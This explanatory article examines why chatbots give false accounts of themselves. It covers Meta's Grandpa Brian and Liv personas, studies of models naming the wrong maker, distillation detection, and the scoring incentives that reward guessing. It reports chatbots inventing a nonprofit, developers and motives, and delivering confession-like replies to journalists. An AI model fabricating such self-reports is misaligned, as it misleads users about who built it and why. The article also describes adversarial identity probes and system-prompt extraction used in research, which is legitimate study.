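# Why chatbots invent answers about themselves when questioned, and why this is called "hallucination"

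## What did a chatbot say when a reporter asked who made it?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. People often ask chatbots which company made them, how it trained them, what instructions they follow, and why they gave a particular answer. Any statement a chatbot makes about these matters is a self-report. Many self-reports are false but read as smoothly as true ones. Developers and many journalists call these false reports hallucinations, the industry's usual word for fluent, confident and false statements from a language model.

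A well-documented case from January 2025 involves AI characters launched by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In September 2023, Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* announced 28 of them, "all with unique backstories". Some used celebrities' faces. For others, including "Grandpa Brian" and "Liv", Meta named no human model. The characters drew little interest. According to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, the surviving profiles had posted nothing since April 2024, though users could still chat with them. On 27 December 2024, the Financial Times published an interview in which Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, described a future of AI accounts with their own bios and pictures. Readers searched for such accounts and found the old ones.

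In *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, CNN's Allison Morrow (2025) described a long exchange with Grandpa Brian, a character that described itself as a retired African-American entrepreneur, born in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrant parents. When Morrow asked who had created it, the chatbot said that a "diverse bunch" of creators had interviewed 100 retirees through a New York City nonprofit called "Seniors Share Wisdom". It said its persona combined a real Brian, who had since died, with the wisdom of the 99 others, and that the real Brian's daughter had consulted for Meta to keep the character authentic.

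Morrow reported that the nonprofit does not exist, and the chatbot later admitted this. When she pressed it on the biography, the chatbot called it "entirely fictionalized", but in the same sentence described it as a composite of the lives of real African-American elders. It had replaced one story about the character's origin with another that Morrow was no more able to check.

The reporter also asked about the race of the developers. An earlier answer had mentioned "African American lead developers". The chatbot now called that "only partially true" and described a diverse team under an Indian-American lead developer, with an African-American consultant "like my daughter". The daughter, who had been the dead man's in the first version, was now Brian's own.

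Morrow asked the chatbot why it had lied. It replied that it had wanted to convey "diversity and representation", and conceded that this had been "a shortcut with the truth". It also partly blamed its creators, who it said had built a whole life for the character so that people would love it like family.

Morrow then asked whether Meta had created the character to drive profit. "Behind the noble goal, yes", the chatbot replied, adding that Meta hoped virtual companions would raise engagement, especially among older users, and bring in advertising revenue. In further replies, it said Meta preferred "emotional manipulation" to the truth and treated the character as a "golden goose". When one of these replies ended with "until you discovered my true nature", Morrow asked what that true nature was. The chatbot answered, "A collection of code, data, and clever deception". Later it compared its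 grandfatherly affection to the tactics of cult leaders.

Finally, Morrow asked when Brian had first appeared on Instagram. Brian said it had appeared on Instagram and Messenger in 2020 and was then tested on unsuspecting users for two years.

### Which of Brian's answers were false

The claim about the nonprofit is the most clearly false, since Morrow reported that no such organisation exists. Without it, the 100 interviews cannot have happened as the chatbot described. Morrow also wrote that there had never been a real Brian or a daughter who advised Meta. Her article gives no outside source for this, and it matches the chatbot's eventual answers under questioning, so it is probably right but less well supported.

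The claimed 2020 launch conflicts with the public record. Meta (2023) listed Brian's profile, "hellograndpabrian", among those it was launching in September 2023. The chatbot's dates are also inconsistent with each other, because two years from 2020 end in 2022, before the announced launch and well before Morrow's conversation. Meta wrote in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) that it had built the models behind its new text products on Llama 2, a language model released in July 2023. Only the chatbot's own text points to an earlier Brian, though a secret predecessor is conceivable.

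Nobody outside Meta could check some of the chatbot's other statements, including both versions of the development team's ethnic makeup, the claimed composite of real elders' lives, and the motive it gave for its earlier false answers. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether anything in the program corresponded to that motive when the chatbot first gave those answers.

Meta quite likely did want these characters to hold users' attention, as the chatbot said. Hayes had told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Meta's apps more "entertaining and engaging", and the company earns money from advertising. But the chatbot had no known access to Meta's deliberations. People have written a lot about how social media companies profit from attention, and a program that had learned from such writing could produce the same sentences without knowing why Meta built Grandpa Brian. Morrow had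 also mentioned profit in a question before the chatbot did.

The chatbot's later replies, which resemble a confession, are no better as evidence than its first story about the nonprofit. When a person admits something against their own interest, the admission carries some weight because the person usually knows the facts and has a reason to hide them. Neither condition was established here. The same program produced both the story and the confessional replies, and those replies included the 2020 launch date, which is wrong on the available record. A commentator in The Irish Times pointed out at the time that the later answers could be just as untrue as the earlier ones.

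Jason Ma was less careful in his Fortune article *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (2025), where he wrote of Brian "giving away the whole game" and of an account that "admitted" what it was for. That wording presents the output as testimony from an insider.

### Liv's account of its makers

Karen Attiah, a columnist, had questioned another of the characters, Liv, in the same week. Liv's Instagram bio read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller", and the profile also had a label identifying it as an AI managed by Meta. Attiah published much of the exchange in *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (The Washington Post, 2025).

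In its early answers, the chatbot said its character was named Olivia Thompson and lived in suburban Chicago with a wife and two children. It said her mother was white, of Irish and Polish descent, and her father was African-American, with family from Georgia. Attiah then asked what prompt the creators had used, and the chatbot named Gloria Pritchett, a character in the television comedy *Modern Family*. When Attiah objected that Pritchett is Latina and straight, the chatbot agreed that the creators should have drawn on other characters. It added that they had admitted they lacked diverse references.

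When Attiah asked about the team's diversity, Liv said it had twelve people: ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. In a later answer, it said the lead creator was "Dr. Rachel Kim". That name seems inconsistent with the headcount, which includes no Asian woman, although a white woman could be called Kim. Attiah noted that an AI advisory group at Meta did consist entirely of white men. But that group is separate from the team that built Liv, so its makeup does not confirm the chatbot's numbers, and Attiah did not take them as fact.

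Other people's chats contradicted the story. Liv presented herself to Attiah as half Black and half white, but the journalist Parker Molloy posted that Liv had told her of growing up in an Italian-American home, and other users reported Ethiopian and Italian roots. In KRCU Public Radio's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), the transcript of an NPR interview, Attiah recalled that these versions were appearing during her own conversation.

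When Attiah asked about the contradiction, the chatbot replied that it had given her friend a false backstory written by Dr. Kim's team, and that talking to Attiah had made it "reclaim my actual identity". It said it chose between the two using "demographic guessing tools" that inferred a user's background from word choice and topic. Reporters repeated this explanation, which would be serious if true, but the only evidence for such tools has come from the chatbot. Its claim to remember the friend's conversation is also doubtful. According to Meta's *Generative AI System Card* (2023), a document for users on how these chatbots work, the system interprets a message using that user's own recent history, and Attiah's question had already told the chatbot what it had supposedly said to her friend.

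Near the end of the conversation, Liv's profile went blank, though the private chat still worked. Attiah asked whether Meta had deleted the profile. As she recalled to NPR, Liv answered that Attiah's criticisms had prompted the deletion, but Meta gave a different reason.

### What Meta said

Meta spokesperson Liz Sweeney told CNN that there was "confusion". She said the Financial Times article was about the company's long-term vision and did not announce a new product, while the accounts in question were part of an early experiment with AI characters. Meta was removing them, she said, because a bug prevented people from blocking them. According to the statement in NBC News' *Meta shuts down AI character accounts on Facebook, Instagram after outcry* (2025), the accounts came from a test launched in 2023 and "were managed by humans".

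People probably weren't typing the answers, though that last phrase could suggest they were. According to Meta's 2023 announcement, the company managed the public profiles and their images, but its AI generated the replies to direct messages.

None of this addressed whether the characters' accounts of themselves were accurate. Only Meta could have compared their answers with the facts, and it did not do so publicly. Morrow asked Meta whether Brian's story was credible, and Sweeney did not respond to her follow-up questions. NBC News reported that Meta had not addressed the authenticity of Liv's claims, and NBC News could not establish whether the developer Liv named was a real employee. NPR asked for comment and got none.

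### How a chatbot produces a reply

Meta's documents from the 2023 launch outline how a system like Grandpa Brian works, and most other chatbots work in much the same way.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. For Meta's characters, that collection included publicly available web pages, licensed material and public posts from Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a longer report on the same products. A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any kind of text, but it doesn't keep to one style or write as one particular speaker.

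Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a manner and an identity. The technical paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes both the pretrained model and Llama 2-Chat, a version trained further for dialogue. In one common form of post-training, people judge the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict their judgements as a score, then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. Meta trained two such scoring models, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

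When deploying a chatbot, the operator can add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. Meta compares it to a lens through which the model interprets what the user writes. The operator might use it to tell the model to be brief, avoid certain subjects, or speak as a grandfather from Harlem. The character the chatbot takes on is called its persona, which can come from post-training, the system prompt, or both.

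The model writes a reply by predicting a likely next word from the text so far, adding it to the text, and repeating this until the reply is complete. (Models actually work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Meta describes five steps: the user's prompt, a safety check on it, the word-by-word generation, some processing of the result, and delivery. None of these steps includes checking a record of who built the system. In the same document, Meta warns that language models cannot verify the accuracy of their own responses. Some chatbots can search the web, which helps with certain questions, but Brian and Liv were not among the few Meta characters that could do so at launch.

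Each reply depends on as much of the conversation so far as the system keeps, including the user's questions and the chatbot's own answers. Meta let users type "/reset-ai" to delete the chatbot's copy of their messages, after which it would continue as if the exchange had never happened. Once the words "Seniors Share Wisdom" had appeared in Morrow's chat, they became part of the text the chatbot used to predict its next words, and so did her doubts about them.

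Generation also involves some deliberate variation, so the same prompt can produce different responses. This offers a simpler explanation for Liv's several families than a secret tool for guessing race. Different users wrote different things, the program varied its output, and each chat then built on whatever background had come up first. This doesn't rule out such a tool, but it means the contradictory stories are no evidence for one.

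### What to call the answers

Meta was already calling such output "hallucinations" in 2023. Its report defined them as information that is fictional or unsupported by facts but stated confidently, and the system card listed "claiming to be a real person" as an example. Morrow's article uses both "hallucinate" and "lying".

Hallucination is distinct from confabulation, lying and deception. A confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in knowledge, given without evidence of an intention to deceive. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. Deception means causing false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome, with or without a literal lie. Checking an answer against the facts, as Morrow did with the nonprofit, can often show that it was a hallucination. Calling it a lie also requires knowing what the speaker believed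 and intended, and we can't tell from the transcript whether Brian lied in that sense.

Brian's and Liv's answers are also hard to trace because Meta deliberately wrote fiction for these characters, and its instructions to them did not appear with the news reports or in its 2023 documents. Parts of the script are visible in the public profiles. Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong* quotes Brian's description as a "retired textile businessman who is always learning", and Liv's two children came from her bio. Brian's birth in Harlem in 1938 could well have come from Meta's writers too. Morrow assumed that much of what she heard did, since she described the answers as a fictionalised story that developers had given the bot to make it seem authentic.

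If Meta's instructions included the nonprofit and the 100 retirees, the chatbot was repeating a false backstory that people had written. If the instructions said only that Brian was a kindly old man from Harlem, the program made up the rest during the chat. The second explanation better fits how the details changed from one answer to the next and how Liv described different parents to different users, since a fixed script would normally give everyone the same parents. This is still an inference, because Meta could have told the character to vary its background. Liv's replies said that Meta had done so, but they are the least reliable evidence in the case.

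## Where does a chatbot's account of itself come from?

Some of Grandpa Brian's false answers may have come from a script that Meta wrote for the persona. But general-purpose assistants, which have no invented life story, also give false answers about who made them. A chatbot's description of itself can draw on text about chatbots from pretraining, post-training examples that gave the model a name and a maker, the system prompt, or what the user has just written. Each of these can supply both true and false information, and a reader usually can't tell which one an answer came from.

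Most of the research concerns one error, identity confusion, in which a model falsely claims to be another model or to come from another company. This error is easy to study because anyone can look up which company released a model.

### Text about chatbots

Pretraining data includes a lot of writing about AI, such as news stories, company announcements and chatbot conversations that people posted online. A model can learn from this writing that OpenAI makes ChatGPT, who runs the large AI companies, and roughly how developers train language models.

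The training text contains very little about the model that is learning from it. Developers gather most of the text before the model exists as a product, so its final name, version number and any published description of its training tend to appear too late to be included. Earlier models may already be famous by then. That probably explains some cases listed in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), in which users asked GPT-4 for its version and it answered GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

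Chatbots have a similar problem describing their training data. Pretraining makes a model better at predicting the documents but does not give it a catalogue of them. A chatbot asked what it learned from can give a sensible answer based on general writing about how companies train such models, but that answer may or may not be true of the chatbot itself. The training text may also name a chief executive or a well-known researcher, but it is unlikely to name the people who worked on a model nobody had announced yet.

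Chatbot conversations posted online mislead more directly, because they contain answers such as "I am ChatGPT" to questions such as "Who are you?" A program that predicts text will tend to answer the same question in the same way. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had been through pretraining only, could hold a normal conversation but often identified itself as GPT. They attribute this to the output of other chatbots in public web data.

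### Identity examples in post-training

Developers can correct this through identity training, which means adding example conversations during post-training in which the assistant gives the right name and maker. The examples can supply any fact the developer includes, though in practice they seem to cover only a name, a company and perhaps a short description.

Lee and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests. They used a program that repeatedly reworded questions about the model's identity to find versions that led to a false claim. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model.

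| Model | After pretraining only | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The falls in false claims are large, but they don't show how much identity examples contributed, because instruction training also changes much else about a model, including how readily it goes along with a strange request. Qwen's false claims almost disappeared while Llama's did not, so instruction training alone does not guarantee a stable identity.

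Later models do better on plain questions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested four reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They sent the questions through each company's API, which lets other software use a model, without a system prompt. One question asked the model which model it was. The others each asked which version of Claude, Gemini or GPT it was, so half of the questions assumed the wrong model family.

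Without any information from an operator, the models named their own family correctly in 314 of 320 trials. The six failures, all from the OpenAI models, were four wrong identifications and two refusals. But none of the four models ever gave its exact name. One would expect this pattern if the training examples included the family name but not the product name, although Lehr and colleagues did not have the training data and could not confirm this.

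### The system prompt

Operators write the system prompt after training ends, so it is the natural place for facts that came too late for training, such as the model's release name, today's date, or the date when its training text stops.

Lehr and colleagues got GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to repeat the opening lines of their system prompts on the companies' websites. All three texts named the model and its maker almost at once. GPT-4o's began, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." These texts need some caution because they are themselves self-reports, and the researchers had only the models' output to go on. Claude's gives August 2023 as the last update to its knowledge, which seems oddly early for a model in use in July 2025. It is easier to believe that the prompts begin with an identity, since three companies' models produced much the same thing.

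The difference between GPT-4o's answers on the website and through the API also fits this explanation. On the website, it named its model family correctly every time, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it corrected them. Through the API, with no system prompt, what was supposed to be the same model usually answered that question by saying it was "based on Claude 2.0", and only one of its 20 replies denied being Claude.

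A single false line in the system prompt can affect a chatbot's account of itself as much as a true one. Lehr and colleagues gave models two names and a list of pronouns, and asked them to put one name beside each word. When GPT-4o was truthfully told that it was ChatGPT, it matched "GPT" with words like "I" and "me" and "Claude" with words like "they" in 98.9% of cases. When the system prompt said it was Claude, the figure fell to 0.1%. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the two names were Gemini and GPT, from 81% to 44%.

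The researchers also told both models that they were Kingo, a made-up language model from a company called Ramp AI. In a related test with pleasant and unpleasant words, both models now gave the pleasant words to Kingo and the unpleasant ones to their real names. The study was mainly about favouritism, and this test measured word pairings rather than answers to "who made you?". But the results suggest that these two models had little that could counteract a false identity in the system prompt.

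The system prompt also omits most facts about the chatbot. The opening lines that Lehr and colleagues published contain nothing about developers or training documents. An operator could add such facts, but has little reason to for an ordinary assistant.

### Hints in the question

A chatbot can pick up any claim about itself from the user's own words, true or false. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had no system prompt and was asked "Which version of Claude are you?", it typically replied that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it.

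Such hints don't always work. When Lehr and colleagues asked the same model which version of GPT it was, it generally said that Google had trained it. GPT-4o, through the API, usually rejected the suggestion that it was Gemini. Both models accepted the name Claude far more readily than each other's names, and the researchers offer two explanations without choosing between them. Leading questions misled a model only when it was already prone to that particular error.

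The language of a question can also influence the answer. Li and colleagues list reports that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Chinese writing about chatbots presumably mentions Wenxin often, so the name would be a likely continuation in that language.

In another reported case, a user writing in Chinese asked Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes and denied that Google had. When the user asked about its relationship with Baidu, Bard repeated that Baidu was its developer, and it still said so after the user switched to English. The user's first question had introduced Baidu's name, and by the time the language changed, the conversation also contained Bard's own earlier answers.

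### How often models name the wrong maker

Li and colleagues made the first systematic count in November 2024. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, translating some of the wording so that a model from an English-speaking country might be questioned in Chinese. Another language model sorted the answers. Seven of the 27 models showed identity confusion, most often by naming the wrong creator.

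That figure is the share of models that gave at least one false answer. It is a poor measure of how often each model went wrong, because the test stopped at a model's first false answer. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the affected models were proprietary, giving two in the text and three in a table. *Just Ask* (2026) later found a similar share, with 11 of 41 models (26.8%) naming the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

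A public controversy over Spark, a model from the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek, prompted the 2024 study. In a conversation that users shared, Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and when asked for technical documentation, it gave a link to OpenAI's site. People suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said that developers often train on the same public data, which in this case included OpenAI links. The explanation is plausible, since a model with no identity training can pick up another model's identity from web text. But it also suited the company, and Li and colleagues note that providers in this position had not published evidence to settle the matter.

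By the time of the study, Spark passed every question, answering each with the same few sentences, which gave its name and maker.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, August 2026) gave 16 newer models a much harder test. It used 12 prompts, three of which included a picture, and ran each prompt in ten separate conversations, for a total of 120 conversations per model, or 90 for text-only models. One AI program asked the questions and a second checked whether the model had answered. If the model evaded the question, the first program could follow up to three times, each time more directly.

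A third program, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the whole conversation and judged it. It decided whether the model had given its correct identity, given a wrong one directly ("I am Y"), given a wrong one indirectly, as in a guess or a story, or given none. If N is the number of conversations, D the number with a direct false claim and I the number with only an indirect one, the two measures are

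strict rate = D / N

lenient rate = (D + I) / N

MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest strict rate, at 82%, and a lenient rate of 96%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus followed, at 74% strict and 92% lenient. At the low end, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano gave a wrong identity in one of 120 conversations, and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast did so in none.

The strict measure is the better guide to identity confusion as defined here, because the lenient one also counts naming the wrong company inside a fictional plot, which is a weaker kind of error than saying "I am Claude". One prompt asked the model to imagine a detective in a low-budget film tracking down the model's origins, and to say which organisation the detective would point to. All ten of MiniMax-M2.5's conversations on this prompt count towards its lenient rate, but it made a direct false claim in only one of them.

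Neither rate measures how often users encounter false identities in ordinary use. Krishna and Jain designed the prompts to induce errors, and hid the question in word puzzles, logical notation, pictures and fiction. Models that declined to answer were asked more questions, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. The system prompts described a helpful assistant or a coding expert but never named the model, whereas the consumer websites that Lehr and colleagues examined seem to supply the name at the start. The answers were also judged by a model. When Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found it inconsistent about which false claims were direct, and they collected no human ratings to measure how often it erred.

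Chatbots may still misidentify themselves often in everyday use. In one of the 12 prompts, which reads much like a real request, a user of several AI services has forgotten which one this is and needs the name to find the right website and sort out a subscription. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 gave a wrong identity in all ten of these conversations, and three other models did so in at least eight. Qwen3.5-Plus did so in only one, despite its high overall rate. A model's average over puzzles and film plots is therefore a poor guide to how it will answer a confused customer, and measuring the everyday rate would require everyday questions and the operator's real system prompt.

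### Training on another model's answers

A false name can also come from distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to pass on abilities cheaply. If some of the teacher's answers include its name and the developer doesn't filter them out, the student learns to give that name as its own.

Identity confusion, such as another company's chatbot saying "I am ChatGPT", can look like evidence of copying. When Li and colleagues surveyed 208 language model users about its causes, 62 chose plagiarism. But a model can also learn such sentences by accident, from chatbot conversations on the public web, so the sentences alone don't show whether copying occurred.

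Li and colleagues tried to decide the question by comparing the models' outputs. They gave the models a standard set of questions, counted how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and measured the distance between the resulting profiles. Versions of the same model had similar profiles, while models with identity confusion generally had profiles far from those of the models they claimed to be. They concluded that the false claims stem from "hallucinations rather than replication or reuse".

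The comparison counts against the crudest form of copying, in which a company puts its own label on ChatGPT. It can't rule out training on ChatGPT's answers, because a model trained on another model's outputs (a "student") may not produce text similar to that of the original (its "teacher"). Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?*. They trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on the outputs of each of five larger models, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's text. A classifier that used only the similarity between texts scored about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

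Patterns in sentence structure worked better. Using common sequences of four parts of speech, Wadhwa and colleagues could pick the right teacher roughly 50 to 70% of the time, against 20% by chance. This partly supports the 2024 study's choice of grammar over vocabulary. But that study compared overall frequencies, which carry less information than sequences, and even the sequences often pointed to the wrong teacher. The 2024 study's own results were also mixed, with some models from rival companies looking alike on one set of questions and different on another.

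A more recent method shows what better evidence would require. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that looking at a student alone is unreliable, and that the problem becomes manageable when an earlier version of the student is available for comparison. They take a candidate teacher's answer y to a question x and measure how poorly each version predicts it. Writing ℓ for the average prediction error per word fragment, S for the student and R for the earlier version, the score is

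f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

A high score means that the student predicts the teacher's answer better than the student's earlier version did. The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. Without it, a candidate that writes simple prose can look like every student's teacher.

The researchers tested this method on 19 student models they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers for each, and it identified the true teacher every time. Comparing text directly worked well when the teacher was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B but failed in every case when it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. An investigator who relied only on textual similarity could therefore miss a student that had learned from another company's model.

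Rawat and colleagues tested the new method only in the simple case of one teacher used in the last stage of training. The calculation also needs the probabilities that the student assigns to text, which companies often withhold. The researchers describe the lineages of modern models as "heavily entangled". A candidate teacher may itself have learned from another candidate.

A chatbot's false statement about itself can be both a hallucination and a copy. A model that learned "I am ChatGPT" from ChatGPT's answers and now repeats it to users is producing what the industry calls a hallucination, but it is also reusing another model's output. "Hallucination" describes the statement and "copying" describes its origin, so showing that a statement is a hallucination does not rule out that it was copied.

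The inference also fails in the other direction. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT outputs, yet Lee and colleagues found that it mostly named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, as its developer. They suspect that Microsoft prepared its identity data carefully. If so, a company can distil another model extensively without this showing in the new model's answer to "who made you?"

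Lee and colleagues nonetheless treat false identity claims as a sign of distillation. In their tests, 32% of the false claims by Alibaba's Qwen-Max referred to Claude, sometimes in wording very close to Claude's own, and they concluded that Qwen-Max had absorbed Claude's safety training. They could be right, but they had no record of the training data, and Qwen-Max could have learned at least some of those sentences from Claude conversations that people had posted. They acknowledge that models also invent answers. Llama, Gemini and GPT all gave answers when asked who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that models had made up during the tests.

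### What identity training can fix

Identity training works well for teaching a chatbot its name and maker. In Krishna and Jain's tests, the strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, both made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest that the newer versions had stronger identity training, but say that this needs further study. Their explanation is reasonable but unproven, because successive versions differ in many ways.

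Training on identity examples also takes far fewer resources than removing every chatbot's self-description from the pretraining text, which Lee and colleagues judge impractical at scale. The examples leave the old self-descriptions in the training data but make a different answer more likely.

That may be why models still give the wrong name when asked unusual questions. Qwen3.6-Plus made 17 direct false claims in its 120 conversations, and 16 of them came from the three prompts with pictures. Nine came from a single puzzle that required the model to fill in missing letters using an image and then answer the question. One possible explanation is that Alibaba's identity examples were mostly plain text, though only Alibaba could confirm that.

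More examples with pictures might close that gap. Operators could still use a system prompt to give the model a different identity, and many want to, because they build products under their own names on other companies' models.

A correct name does not make the rest of a chatbot's self-report more reliable. Identity training teaches particular answers, so a model can learn to name its company without learning who worked there or which documents they used. Grandpa Brian correctly named Meta as its company but still invented a nonprofit. To cover questions about staff, data and motives, a developer would have to write examples for those too, each with either a true answer or an admission that the model doesn't know.

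## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or says "I don't know" instead of guessing. When Morrow asked Grandpa Brian who had created it, the program could have abstained, but it invented an answer about a nonprofit and 100 retirees.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces this tendency to two stages of development. Pretraining produces a model that makes false statements about facts it had no way to learn. Later, developers compare models using tests on which guessing raises the score.

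"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Why true training text still leads to errors

Models repeat mistakes from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would make errors even if every statement in that text were true. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new sentences because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the text, a model can't work it out from the rest.

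The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. It uses a large set of statements, half drawn from true training text and half picked at random from plausible falsehoods. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", is to label each statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every text and can label a text valid if that probability is above a fixed threshold. A model that labels many statements wrongly must also generate many falsehoods, under conditions that the formula below makes exact.

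Write V for the set of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and E for the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set, and the threshold is 1/|E|. For any pretrained model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixed set that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
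- δ (delta) is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the writing it learned from.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to mislabel a statement. Suppose the model labels a falsehood as valid. That falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixed set, because the errors share half of the set equally. But the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.

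The model can also label true texts as errors. Suppose these texts make up 40% of the training distribution, and therefore 20% of the mixed set. Apart from the gap δ, the model must then assign 40% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. True texts can account for only a little of that, because each gets at most 1/|E| and all of them together get at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

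Birthdays show how strong the bound can be. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. Suppose someone's birthday never appeared in training and a truthful text would always give the date. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date as an error. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up the whole valid half of the mixed set, so err_iiv is one half. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound requires an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

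In the same example, a model that always writes "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training distribution. This makes δ equal to 1, so the bound no longer requires any errors.

Pretraining normally keeps δ small. It adjusts the model to give higher probability to the text it learns from. If the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve the fit, so training tends to remove the gap. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

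Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. A pretrained model imitates how often people state a fact and how often they say they don't know it. People who write about a birthday have usually looked it up, so most of their sentences give a date, and the model presumably learns to give one too.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of such errors depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their number from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

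The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once. The birdwatcher's list of species is probably far from complete, and about a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. The same reasoning applies to facts that appear only once in the training data. The model may well reproduce some of them correctly, but if there are many of them, many other facts probably never appeared at all.

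The full version of this result gives a minimum that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for chance. With a million examples and δ at zero, it reduces the guaranteed minimum in the birthday example from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%. The 20% figure therefore applies only to a very large collection of facts. It also depends on the assumption that the facts are completely arbitrary, with no connection between one person's birthday and another's.

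Models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text. An experimental study by other researchers largely confirmed the link between mistakes and facts that appear only once, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work published in *Nature*.

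Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear in several places, such as library records and authors' own web pages, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, answering two or three, probably because models process text in fragments of words instead of letters. A false answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training text.

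The proof covers only models that fit their training text well, as pretrained models do. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle make a chatbot behave much more like this program, though it would then answer a narrower range of questions.

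### How scoring rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" scores 0. A guess can never score lower than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

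The result changes if errors cost something. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and "I don't know" becomes the better reply. In general, if p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for an error, a guess earns

p − (1 − p)L

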